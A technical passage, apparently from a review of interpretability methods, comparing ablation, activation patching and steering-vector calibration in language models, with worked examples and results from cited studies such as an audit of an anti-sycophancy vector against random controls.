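| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Resample | Value from another random prompt | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Optimal | Constant that does the least damage | 1 | 0.91 |

Resampling does more damage than mean ablation, even though it inserts values that the component actually produces. In the example with singular and plural subjects, the mean squared change is 38.5 for zero ablation, 2.5 for mean ablation and 5 for resampling. Resampling often gives a sentence with a singular subject the value for a plural one, or the reverse.

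The low damage of optimal ablation is expected, because the method minimizes damage. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, since a random replacement is a mixture of constants and none of them beats the best one. The rank correlation is better evidence that the method measures something useful. On a narrow task, optimal ablation can understate a component's importance, because the constant can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name. A component that provides this information will then look unimportant. The task mean has the same weakness.

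The choice of ablation can change how well a circuit, the subset of components that researchers believe performs a task, appears to work. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring the damage. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson's search found IOI circuits that were smaller than the one researchers had built by hand, and testing them caused 84 to 85 percent less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one reduced the damage by only 29 percent. Much of the hand-built circuit's apparent failure may therefore have come from spoofing by the components outside it.

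Other work suggests that the choice of ablation method changes the measured sizes of effects more than it changes which effects are largest. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small and found that the first feed-forward sublayer was the most important component under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from another prompt. The size of the contrast it measured depended on the method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation was too aggressive, so a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

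Mean ablation can also be too weak to distinguish between groups of attention heads. A head's output is its average plus a deviation that depends on the input, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. When *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) mean-ablated two groups of heads, one linked to reasoning and one from the base model, performance fell from about 60 to about 50 in both cases. The paper used zero ablation instead, and interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

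### How ablation amplifies what remains

Removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the next normalization layer amplifies everything else. In the example above, the activation has norm 25 and projection 7. Setting the projection to zero reduces the norm to 24, which makes the rest of the activation 4.2 percent larger after normalization than it would be without the ablation. Setting the projection to its mean reduces the norm to 24.7 and amplifies the rest by only 1.1 percent.

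Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this rescaling can hide part of a component's effect. They studied self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated component. Let S be the final normalization's denominator before the ablation and S′ the denominator after it. If no later layer responds, the logit of the correct token changes by

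(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · D,

where D is the change in what the component itself adds to that logit. Suppose the logit is 12, measured relative to the average over all tokens, and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Ablating the head makes D = −0.5. If the final norm also falls from 25 to 24, the first term is +0.50 and the second is −0.52. The logit falls by only 0.02, and the head looks irrelevant.

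Norms tend to fall because components' outputs often point in similar directions, especially when they promote the same next token. Subtracting a head's output then shortens the total, and an unrelated replacement doesn't restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head helped the correct answer most. The normalization denominator fell on 91 percent of those tokens with resampling, 99 percent with the mean and 100 percent with zeros. They chose the head because it showed the effect well. For another head in the last layer, where only normalization could change in response to the ablation, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

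They estimate that normalization contributes around 30 percent on average, but they describe this figure once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair, so it is only a rough guide.

Self-repair also has causes unrelated to the norm. Some neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes, and stop doing so when the head is ablated. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect inside attention. If a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, suppressing one attention score shifts the weight to the other token, and the output doesn't change.

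### When to freeze the normalization scale

A researcher can remove the rescaling by saving every normalization denominator from the unmodified run and reusing it in the ablated run. In the example above, the logit would then fall by the full 0.5.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used this control in a search for backup heads, which have little effect until other heads fail. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name in the IOI task. Removing all three lowered the margin between the correct and the competing name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated for much of the loss. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each candidate head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked the candidates by how much the effect grew.

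Gong and colleagues score the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Freezing the normalization denominators raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, which cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.9 to 1.7 percent. The known backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. In this circuit, rescaling mostly added background noise, and the backup heads' response was real. The strength of the disturbance did not explain the result either, since removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave an AUC of only about 0.40.

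Freezing the normalization denominators makes sense for measuring what a component contributes or finding which later components take over from it. It is the wrong choice for predicting how the model will behave without the component, since the real model will renormalize. Freezing also creates an unnatural state. If an ablation halves the norm of the stream, sublayers with frozen denominators receive inputs at about half their usual size, which ordinary normalization would prevent. For large ablations, it is safer to run both versions and report the difference. Freezing removes only self-repair through normalization, so attention can still shift and neurons can still stop cancelling the component's output.

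Edin and colleagues apply the same idea to attribution methods that estimate importance from gradients. They let normalization work as usual when the model runs and hold its scale constant only when they compute the gradients. As an alternative to freezing the scale, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation.

### The donor sets the size of a patch

A patch can replace an activation along just one direction. With p_B for the projection in the run that receives the patch and p_A for the projection in the donor run, the change is

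h ← h + (p_A − p_B)s.

A patch's size is the natural difference between the two prompts' activations, so it varies from pair to pair. In the earlier example, patching from the singular sentence at 4 into the plural one at 8 moves the activation by 4, while patching from 5 into 7 moves it by 2. Both patches are meant to turn a plural subject into a singular one, but the first is twice as strong. If the weaker patch fails, the donor may have been too similar to the original prompt. Very different donors cause another problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates also include interactions with other components, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

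Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, such as "Eiffel Tower", instead of using a second prompt. They then restore one component at a time to see which brings back the answer. The size of the noise is a strength setting that is easy to overlook. Zhang and Nanda follow the usual convention of setting it to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. At that setting, the noise is about 2.1 times (3/√2) as long as the difference between the embeddings of two random tokens, and it almost never points toward a real word.

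Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the key words by similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" by "Colosseum". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important feed-forward layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, word replacement gave the sharper result.

Results on the IOI task suggest what goes wrong with noise. On unmodified prompts, the name mover heads gave 58 percent of their attention to the correct name. Replacing one name with the other kept this pattern but switched the names' roles, whereas noise split the attention, 26 percent to one name and 21 percent to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that guide the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. They recommend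 word replacement wherever a suitable word exists.

When there is none, a learned constant may be better than noise. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with such a constant, then restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. The most important group recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, compared with 20.2 percent under noise. Groups in a range that seemed unimportant recovered 1.7 percent, compared with 7.0 percent under noise. The higher peak is partly due to training the constant to make the restoration succeed. The lower values are stronger evidence for the method because that training would not explain them.

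### Dormant pathways

A patch can have a natural size and still work through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

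With x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We patch from a donor run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction because of the disconnected unit, and the patch adds half of that unit's difference to the dormant unit. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch is half as long as the full difference between the two runs, so a check for unusually large patches would not flag it. Weakening the patch does not fix the problem, because at half strength the output is 3 but the second unit is still active, which never happens in a normal run.

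In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward sublayer computes 3,072 hidden values and projects them down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the sublayer's output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in such a sublayer and another in the residual stream, so that patching along either would change which name the model predicts in the IOI task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. A reduction of 100 percent means that the average difference is zero.

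| Patch | Feed-forward sublayer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the feed-forward sublayer, most of the effect depends on the "disconnected" part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction has neither problem, although "disconnected" is defined more loosely there, as whatever three name mover heads do not read. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the sublayer's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern in factual recall, where a patch along one direction changed the city in which the model placed a landmark.

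In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that the third unit in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the real carrier, also fails the test. They calculate that a patch along that unit gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 when its disconnected part is removed.

That number depends on a choice of scale. The calculation removes the disconnected part of the direction and leaves the remainder shorter, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network it restores the full output of 5, both for the real carrier and for the direction that uses the dormant unit. With rescaling, the test therefore doesn't reject the real carrier, but it also can't distinguish the two directions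 in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that relabelling the hidden units can swap the roles of the two directions, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't settle what counts as real.

Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the experiments. The feed-forward patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They also object that each factual direction was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that a 47 percent shift matters even if the prediction rarely changes, because several components usually contribute to a prediction. Both sides agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues' own search changed the prediction in 70 percent of cases in the residual stream and 4 percent in the feed-forward sublayer.

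The most useful check on a promising direction is to patch the whole activation. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation has almost none, the direction patch may be working through a dormant pathway or separating two effects that normally cancel. The original prompts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Activations the model never produces

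Combining parts of two natural activations can create an unnatural one, and dormant pathways are one case of this. Suppose all natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate comes from a natural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the natural activations could form, patching coordinates in every combination eventually produces points outside the shape. It also measures such departures in real models, for shifts by a mean difference and for patches along learned directions.

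Matching the overall statistics of natural activations does not prevent this. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) drew random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations in GPT-2 small, then disturbed both kinds and measured how much this changed the final layer's activations. Real activations sat on flatter plateaus, meaning that disturbances around them changed the final layer less. An intervention can therefore have an ordinary length, lie in an ordinary range and still leave the model unusually sensitive to disturbances.

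An intervention can push activations outside their natural range and still be valid. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* credits Grant and colleagues with analysing when such departures are harmless, but notes that their training penalty reduces departures in general rather than just the harmful ones. To find out which are harmful, the paper adds pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. Because the researchers know where the pathways are, they can score methods for detecting interventions that use them.

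Another approach is to move the steered activation back toward the natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes work by Luo and colleagues, who do this with a generative model trained on natural activations. The correction is another change to the activation, with its own direction and length, so researchers should measure ρ and the projection onto the steering direction again after applying it.

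## Comparing directions at equal strength

To compare two steering directions fairly, a researcher needs a rule for making their strengths equal. If vector A is added at a relative strength ρ of 0.5 and vector B at 0.2, A may work better only because it is applied more strongly. Using the same coefficient for both doesn't make their strengths equal if the vectors differ in length. The same problem arises when a researcher uses random vectors as a baseline to show that an effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

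### Four rules for equal strength

| Rule | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal norm | Length of the whole change | Change in the output; how the length is split between positions |
| Equal norm at each position | Length of the change at every token | Change in the output |
| Equal KL on neutral prompts | Average change in the output on unrelated text | Length; change in the output on the test prompts |
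| Equal KL on the test input | Size of the change in the output on that input | Length; which tokens gain probability |

A fifth rule is to match the concept score, as Aparin and Gaintseva did for their six operations. It suits comparisons of different operations on one direction better than comparisons of different directions.

An early experiment showed that interventions with equal norm can produce different KL. Turner and colleagues drew random vectors and scaled them to the norm of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each token position. Over dozens of prompts in GPT-2-XL, the random vectors changed the next-token distribution more than the anger vector did. At a coefficient of 1, the random vectors made little visible difference to the text. At 10, where the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation, the text changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before.

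The kind of randomness matters too. Turner and colleagues built a vector from a string of random typing and rescaled it to a similar norm, and it disrupted the text. A model can evidently be robust to a vector of random numbers and still be sensitive to one it could have produced itself from strange input.

### Why equal norms can give unequal KL

For a small change,

KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv.

Here c is the coefficient, written α in the other sections, and F is the local Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the next-token distribution responds to a small change in each direction. When the vector is added just before the logits, vᵀFv is the variance of the logit changes at c = 1, so the approximation is the same one that Entesari and colleagues use. When the vector is added earlier, F also reflects how the later layers transform it.

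Suppose activations have two dimensions and F has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that a behaviour score rises by 2 per unit along the first axis and by 1 per unit along the second. For three directions of length one:

| Direction | vᵀFv | KL at length 0.2 | Effect at length 0.2 | Length that gives KL 0.08 | Effect at KL 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
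| M = (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Direction A can have twice the effect of direction B at equal norm but half the effect of B at equal KL divergence. Both results are correct because the first compares effect per unit of length and the second compares effect per unit of disturbance to the output. The second comparison is usually more relevant to side effects.

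F also changes from prompt to prompt. If a vector raises one of two possible tokens by 4 logits per unit, vᵀFv is 4 when the tokens are equally likely and only 0.16 when one has a probability of 99 percent. Two directions with equal KL on one set of prompts may therefore differ in KL on another.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to larger changes in the activation just before the logits. They ask which change reaches a given probe score with the least KL. Adding the probe's weights to the activation gives the shortest change, which may not be the least disruptive. Their method, dual steering, instead adds the weights to the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors, then finds the activation that produces this new average.

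In the two-dimensional example, a small dual step points along (0.5, 4), which is almost B. When Park and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B from plain verbs to third-person verbs, ordinary addition gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved the probability directly from words such as "maintain" to words such as "maintains". If low KL is the goal, F therefore affects both the best direction and the strength.

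The quadratic formula fails at high strength. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measured KL while steering a model's answer from one US state to another. KL rose roughly linearly between multipliers of 5 and 20, with a slope that differed between pairs of states. Each line rests on only three multipliers, but the results are reason enough to measure KL at the strengths being compared instead of extrapolating from a small one.

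### SteerCheck: 960 controls at equal KL

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested whether a vector against sycophancy does more than other vectors that disturb the model equally. The vector was a difference of means at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. For this vector and every control, a search set the coefficient so that the mean KL over 16 tokens on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. The search never used the behaviour scores.

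There were 320 controls in each of three families:

- Random directions can point anywhere in activation space.
- Subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized directions come from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but a coin toss decides whether to reverse each pair's difference before averaging.

The behaviour score is the difference between the logits of two answers, averaged over 128 questions. The real vector raised it by 4.23.

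| Controls | 95th percentile of their effects | Controls that beat the vector | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had required a p-value below 0.01, so the vector passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third. It would have passed if two controls had beaten it instead of four.

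The cosines explain much of this pattern. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector has a standard deviation of 1/√5,120, or about 0.014. Random controls are therefore nearly perpendicular to the vector, so beating them shows only that the vector has more effect than unrelated directions. Sign-randomized controls can instead be too similar to the vector. All four that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it.

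Giving each pair's difference a random sign still leaves much of the original direction. Suppose each difference has length 1 and a component of 0.6 along the mean difference. When n pairs are averaged with random signs, these components mostly cancel and leave about 0.6/√n. The rest of each difference mostly cancels too, so the whole vector has a length of about 1/√n, and the typical size of its cosine with the original direction is still 0.6, however many pairs are collected. Matching the KL then scales the shrunken vector back up. In Qwen3-14B the corresponding ratio was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Over 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

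Luo and colleagues still count the vector as failing the test, because the p-value is valid if the two signs are interchangeable when the labels carry no information. But they argue that the overlap limits what the comparison can distinguish. The failure is weak evidence that the direction is wrong, since the test compares the vector with near-copies of itself.

### How the effect depends on the cosine

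Since every control had a similar KL, Luo and colleagues could also look at how the effect varied with the cosine. They pooled all 960:

| Mean cosine with the vector | Effect, as a share of the vector's own |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect depends on direction, and reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90. But random vectors averaged 26.5 percent of the vector's effect, so about a quarter of the apparent success doesn't depend on choosing a direction related to sycophancy. Perhaps any disturbance of this size weakens the model's tendency to agree, although the study did not test that.

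The flat top of the curve makes it harder to identify the right direction. A vector with a cosine of only 0.3 produces nearly three quarters of the effect, so a vector can score highly at matched KL even if its direction is far off. The curve comes from a single behaviour, layer and model, and it pools families that differ in more than their cosine. Luo and colleagues also did this analysis after seeing the main results.

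### The rest of the audit

The second part of the full test measured the vector's effect on the questions where it did worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.50, so the vector moved at least seven questions the wrong way by 1.5 logits or more. It failed this part against all three families, and so failed the full test. Luo and colleagues do not know how often this part would detect a good vector, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence of no effect.

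To find out whether any vector could pass, they ran the full test on four new cases with 999 controls per family. Vectors for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxicity passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three still passed when a further check allowed slight departures from the randomness assumption behind the p-values.

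Comparing vectors at equal strength also doesn't show whether a vector does what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They scored both models in two ways, and in all four cases the anti-sycophancy vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the model contradict users in general, which is a direction error.

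Even the fourth case, in Qwen, was less convincing in actual answers. Its score improved when the user was wrong, but its accuracy fell from 79.7 to 78.1 percent. Three people then rated free-text answers. With steering, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when users were wrong and did no worse when they were right. Qwen's gain with mistaken users was under 2 points and could have been due to chance.

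### How many random controls, and what they should show

The number of controls limits how firm the conclusion can be. A vector that beats all B controls gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(B + 1), which is 0.17 for 5 controls and 0.048 for 20. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 controls per family, but correcting for three families raised the lowest possible p-value to 0.03, so no vector could have passed the test at 0.01.

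A few controls are enough to estimate an average effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors with the same norm as the steering vector and subtracts their effects separately for each answer format. Subtracting within each format matters because a format may respond to any disturbance. The mean standardized effect was about 5 for three of the four formats and about 0 for the fourth, and replacing one random vector with another changed these means by less than 0.5.

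Some studies also require random directions to have no effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires three results to support a causal claim about a direction for Paris over Tokyo: the direction favours Paris, the direction for Tokyo reverses the effect, and random directions do not favour Paris. The reversal is a useful addition, but the third condition would reject the anti-sycophancy vector above, which clearly outperformed random directions. Reporting how far a vector's effect exceeds that of random directions is more informative than requiring random directions to have no effect.

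Without controls, a success rate can also be hard to interpret. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for 3,000 questions and tried to raise or lower the model's preference for one answer. They counted a question as a success if some strength moved the preference further than 95 percent of random directions did, without comparable damage to related or general questions. At one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the best method succeeded on 12.3 percent of questions and random directions on 8.9 percent. The random rate can exceed 5 percent because each direction is tested twice, once for raising the preference and once for lowering it. In Qwen3.5-2B, with strengths matched by relative norm, the same method succeeded on 31.2 percent and random directions on 7.2 percent.

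### Matching patches from a sparse autoencoder

The choice of rule can also change results when two interventions are almost the same. A sparse autoencoder's encoder quickly estimates each feature's coefficient in an activation, but a least-squares refit can find different coefficients that reconstruct the activation at least as well. A patch built from the refitted coefficients differs slightly from the encoder's patch in direction and size.

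Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared such patches on subject-verb agreement. They ran the model on a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, then copied the difference in a small group of features from one run (the donor) into the other. The patch "transfers" if the model then gives a higher probability to the donor sentence's verb, such as "are" rather than "is". They used the encoder's patch as the reference, rescaled the refitted patch under different rules, and measured the gap between the two patches' effects in logits.

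On 304 new inputs in Llama 3.1 8B, the reference patch transferred in 175 cases:

| Rule for the refitted patch | Mean gap | Transfers lost | Transfers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.213 | 3 | 9 |
| Equal total norm | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| Equal norm at each position | 0.134 | 10 | 2 |
| Equal KL | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal KL, leaving out "is" and "are" | 0.029 | 2 | 0 |

Matching the total norm barely reduced the mean gap and lost more transfers than no rescaling. These gaps are small compared with the reference patch's median effect of 3.3 logits on earlier sentences in the same model, but they matter when an answer is close to the boundary. In one sentence about a schoolgirl, the logit of "is" started 4.92 above that of "are". The reference patch lowered it to 0.23 below. The refitted patch lowered it to 0.21 below at equal KL, but only to 0.03 above at equal norm. A researcher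 using equal norm would have concluded that the refitted features do not carry the subject's number.

Giving the refitted patch a better coefficient for each input removed about nine tenths of the original gap, so most of that gap was a scale error. Comparing at equal KL also gave smaller mean gaps than comparing at equal total norm in all five earlier sets of inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether patches could switch "himself" and "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, and there equal norm at each position worked best. On the 24 inputs where all three rules could be applied, the mean gap was 0.012 with that rule, 0.047 with equal KL and 0.085 with equal total norm. The two patches pointed in almost the same direction, with a mean cosine of 0.998, but distributed their norm differently across tokens. Correcting that difference requires a separate coefficient for each position rather than one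 for the whole patch. Zhang and colleagues could not calculate a confidence interval for this comparison with only 24 inputs.

### Why matching on the test input is only a diagnostic

To match KL on the test input, a researcher has to run the reference intervention on that input, record its output and then try up to 21 coefficients for the other intervention. Anyone who could do this in deployment would already have the reference output and would not need the other intervention.

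Matching KL divergence is also partly circular. If "is" and "are" share all the probability, the KL depends only on the margin between them, so two patches that shift this margin the same way and have equal KL must have equal effects, whatever their directions in activation space. Leaving the two answers out of the KL reduces this problem, but other words, such as "was" and "were", could still carry the same information. On 40 gender inputs, leaving out the answers gave a mean gap of 0.139, compared with 0.089 without rescaling, even though the remaining KL matched on every input.

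A separate coefficient for each input can hide real differences in direction. Zhang and colleagues constructed patches that had the reference's norm at every position but deliberately pointed in a different direction, with a median cosine of 0.83. In Gemma 2 9B, matching the KL reduced the mean gap from 0.75 to 0.03 on the 478 inputs where a match existed. The effect here is one number per input, which one free coefficient can often reproduce, so the small gap is poor evidence that the patches change the rest of the output in the same way. The 26 inputs without a match had a larger mean gap to begin with, 1.98, so leaving them out would make the method look better than it is.

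In practice, the coefficient has to come from other inputs. When Zhang and colleagues chose one shared coefficient that way, the benefit mostly disappeared in the larger model:

| Model | Mean gap before rescaling | Shared coefficient | Coefficient for each input | Inputs that the shared coefficient made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 216 of 346 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 24 of 64 |

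Matching on the test input still helps show whether a disagreement could be due to scale. If a large gap remains at equal KL, the two interventions differ in more than overall strength.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

Even a good rule can mislead if the comparison uses only one strength. These are invented trait scores from 0 to 100 for two vectors and a set of random controls. Without steering, the score is 8.

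| Mean KL on neutral prompts | Vector A | Vector B | Random, median | Random, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 42 | 11 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 70 | 14 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 58 | 12 | 33 |

Vector A is better up to a KL of 0.1, and vector B is better from 0.3 upward. At 0.03, B is hardly distinguishable from a random direction that happens to perform well. If the application allows a KL of only 0.1, A is the better choice, even though B has the higher peak.

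To choose between vectors in practice, we can also compare each at its own best strength under a shared limit on damage. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj considered only coefficients that kept the estimated loss on three capability tests within a limit, chose the one with the largest gain, and fixed it before testing on new questions. The learned vectors clearly outperformed norm-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls. But with a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings still showed a gain and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7 percent with a limit of three points.

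A fair comparison can combine these precautions:

1. Fix the layer, token positions, test prompts and scoring method, and choose the matching rule before looking at any behaviour scores. Equal KL on neutral prompts is a good default for comparing directions, and a shared damage limit is better for choosing one to use.
2. Calibrate every vector and every control by the same rule. Include random directions, and add sign-randomized ones if the claim is that the labels matter. Report the cosine of each control with the vector.
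3. Use enough controls for the conclusion. Five can show a typical random effect, but a test at the 1 percent level needs at least 100, and about 300 if it corrects for three families.
4. Measure at least five strengths, from almost no change in the output to clear damage, and also reverse the sign. Plot the effect of each vector against KL, together with the median and 95th percentile of the random controls.
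5. Repeat the comparison at equal norm. If the ranking changes, report both results with the norms and KL values.
6. Keep the inputs and directions that could not be matched in the results, and count them separately.
7. Confirm the result on new prompts at the chosen strengths, including prompts on which the behaviour would be wrong, such as a correct user for a vector against sycophancy.

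## Reusing a calibrated strength in a new setting

People often reuse a strength chosen on short chat questions in other settings, such as longer conversations, other languages, larger models or agents that call tools. The strength curve can shift sideways in the new setting, so that the same effect needs a different strength. The reachable effect, meaning the largest effect available while the output stays coherent, can also rise or fall. Retuning the strength corrects a sideways shift, but it cannot restore a reachable effect that has fallen.

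### Two ways a strength curve can change

The original column below repeats the illustrative sweep that led to ρ = 0.4. The two new settings are also invented. Each cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score.

| ρ | Original | New setting A | New setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 / 91 | 12 / 92 | 14 / 90 |
| 0.3 | 42 / 88 | 18 / 91 | 24 / 85 |
| 0.4 | 63 / 82 | 34 / 89 | 34 / 72 |
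| 0.5 | 73 / 74 | 49 / 86 | 40 / 55 |
| 0.6 | 77 / 60 | 63 / 82 | 38 / 35 |
| 0.8 | 55 / 28 | 74 / 69 | 15 / 12 |

At the old strength, the trait score falls from 63 to 34 in both new settings. In setting A, every effect requires 1.5 times the original strength, so raising ρ to 0.6 restores the score to 63. In setting B, the text becomes incoherent before the trait becomes strong. With a coherence limit of 75, the researcher has to lower ρ to 0.3 and accept a trait score of 24.

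Setting A recovers fully only because its coherence curve moved with its trait curve. If only the trait curve had moved, coherence at ρ = 0.6 would still be 60, and that strength would violate the limit. A sideways shift in the trait curve can therefore also reduce the largest effect reachable within the limit.

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) gives an example of an effect that steering could reach in one model but not in another. The researchers used the same method to build a vector for answering in French for a Qwen model and a Llama model, and tried strengths from 0.025 to 0.8. In Qwen, 76.7 percent of answers were in clean, coherent French at a strength of 0.2. In Llama, none of these strengths produced any such answers, because the vector changed the language but destroyed coherence. Similarly, vectors for occupational roles raised mean adherence to the role above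 the unsteered level in 37 of 70 combinations of strength and injection site in Qwen, but in none of 103 in Llama.

### From chat to tool-using agents

In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) measured the sideways shift between single-turn chat and a ReAct agent, which alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Both prompts contained exactly the same task, but the agent's was three to five times as long, and only the chat prompt had an instruction about compliance. The agent's tools were dummies that always returned the same values.

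The vector, a difference of means, made models refuse requests. For each model, Pinto tested at least five strengths over at least a fourfold range on 200 prompts and fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting. Pinto then compared the half-effect strengths, where the fitted curve is midway between its two plateaus.

| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent as a share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
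| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | – | 62% |

The smaller Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. So a rule such as "use less strength in agents" would have helped in two of these models and hurt in Llama.

The evidence for an upward shift is weaker than the evidence for a downward one, because it comes from Llama alone. When Pinto refitted the curves under a stricter rule that excluded the highest strengths, the interval for Llama's shift widened to include zero. The study was also less likely to detect upward shifts, because its checks excluded more cases at high strength.

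### Why one strength gives a misleading ratio

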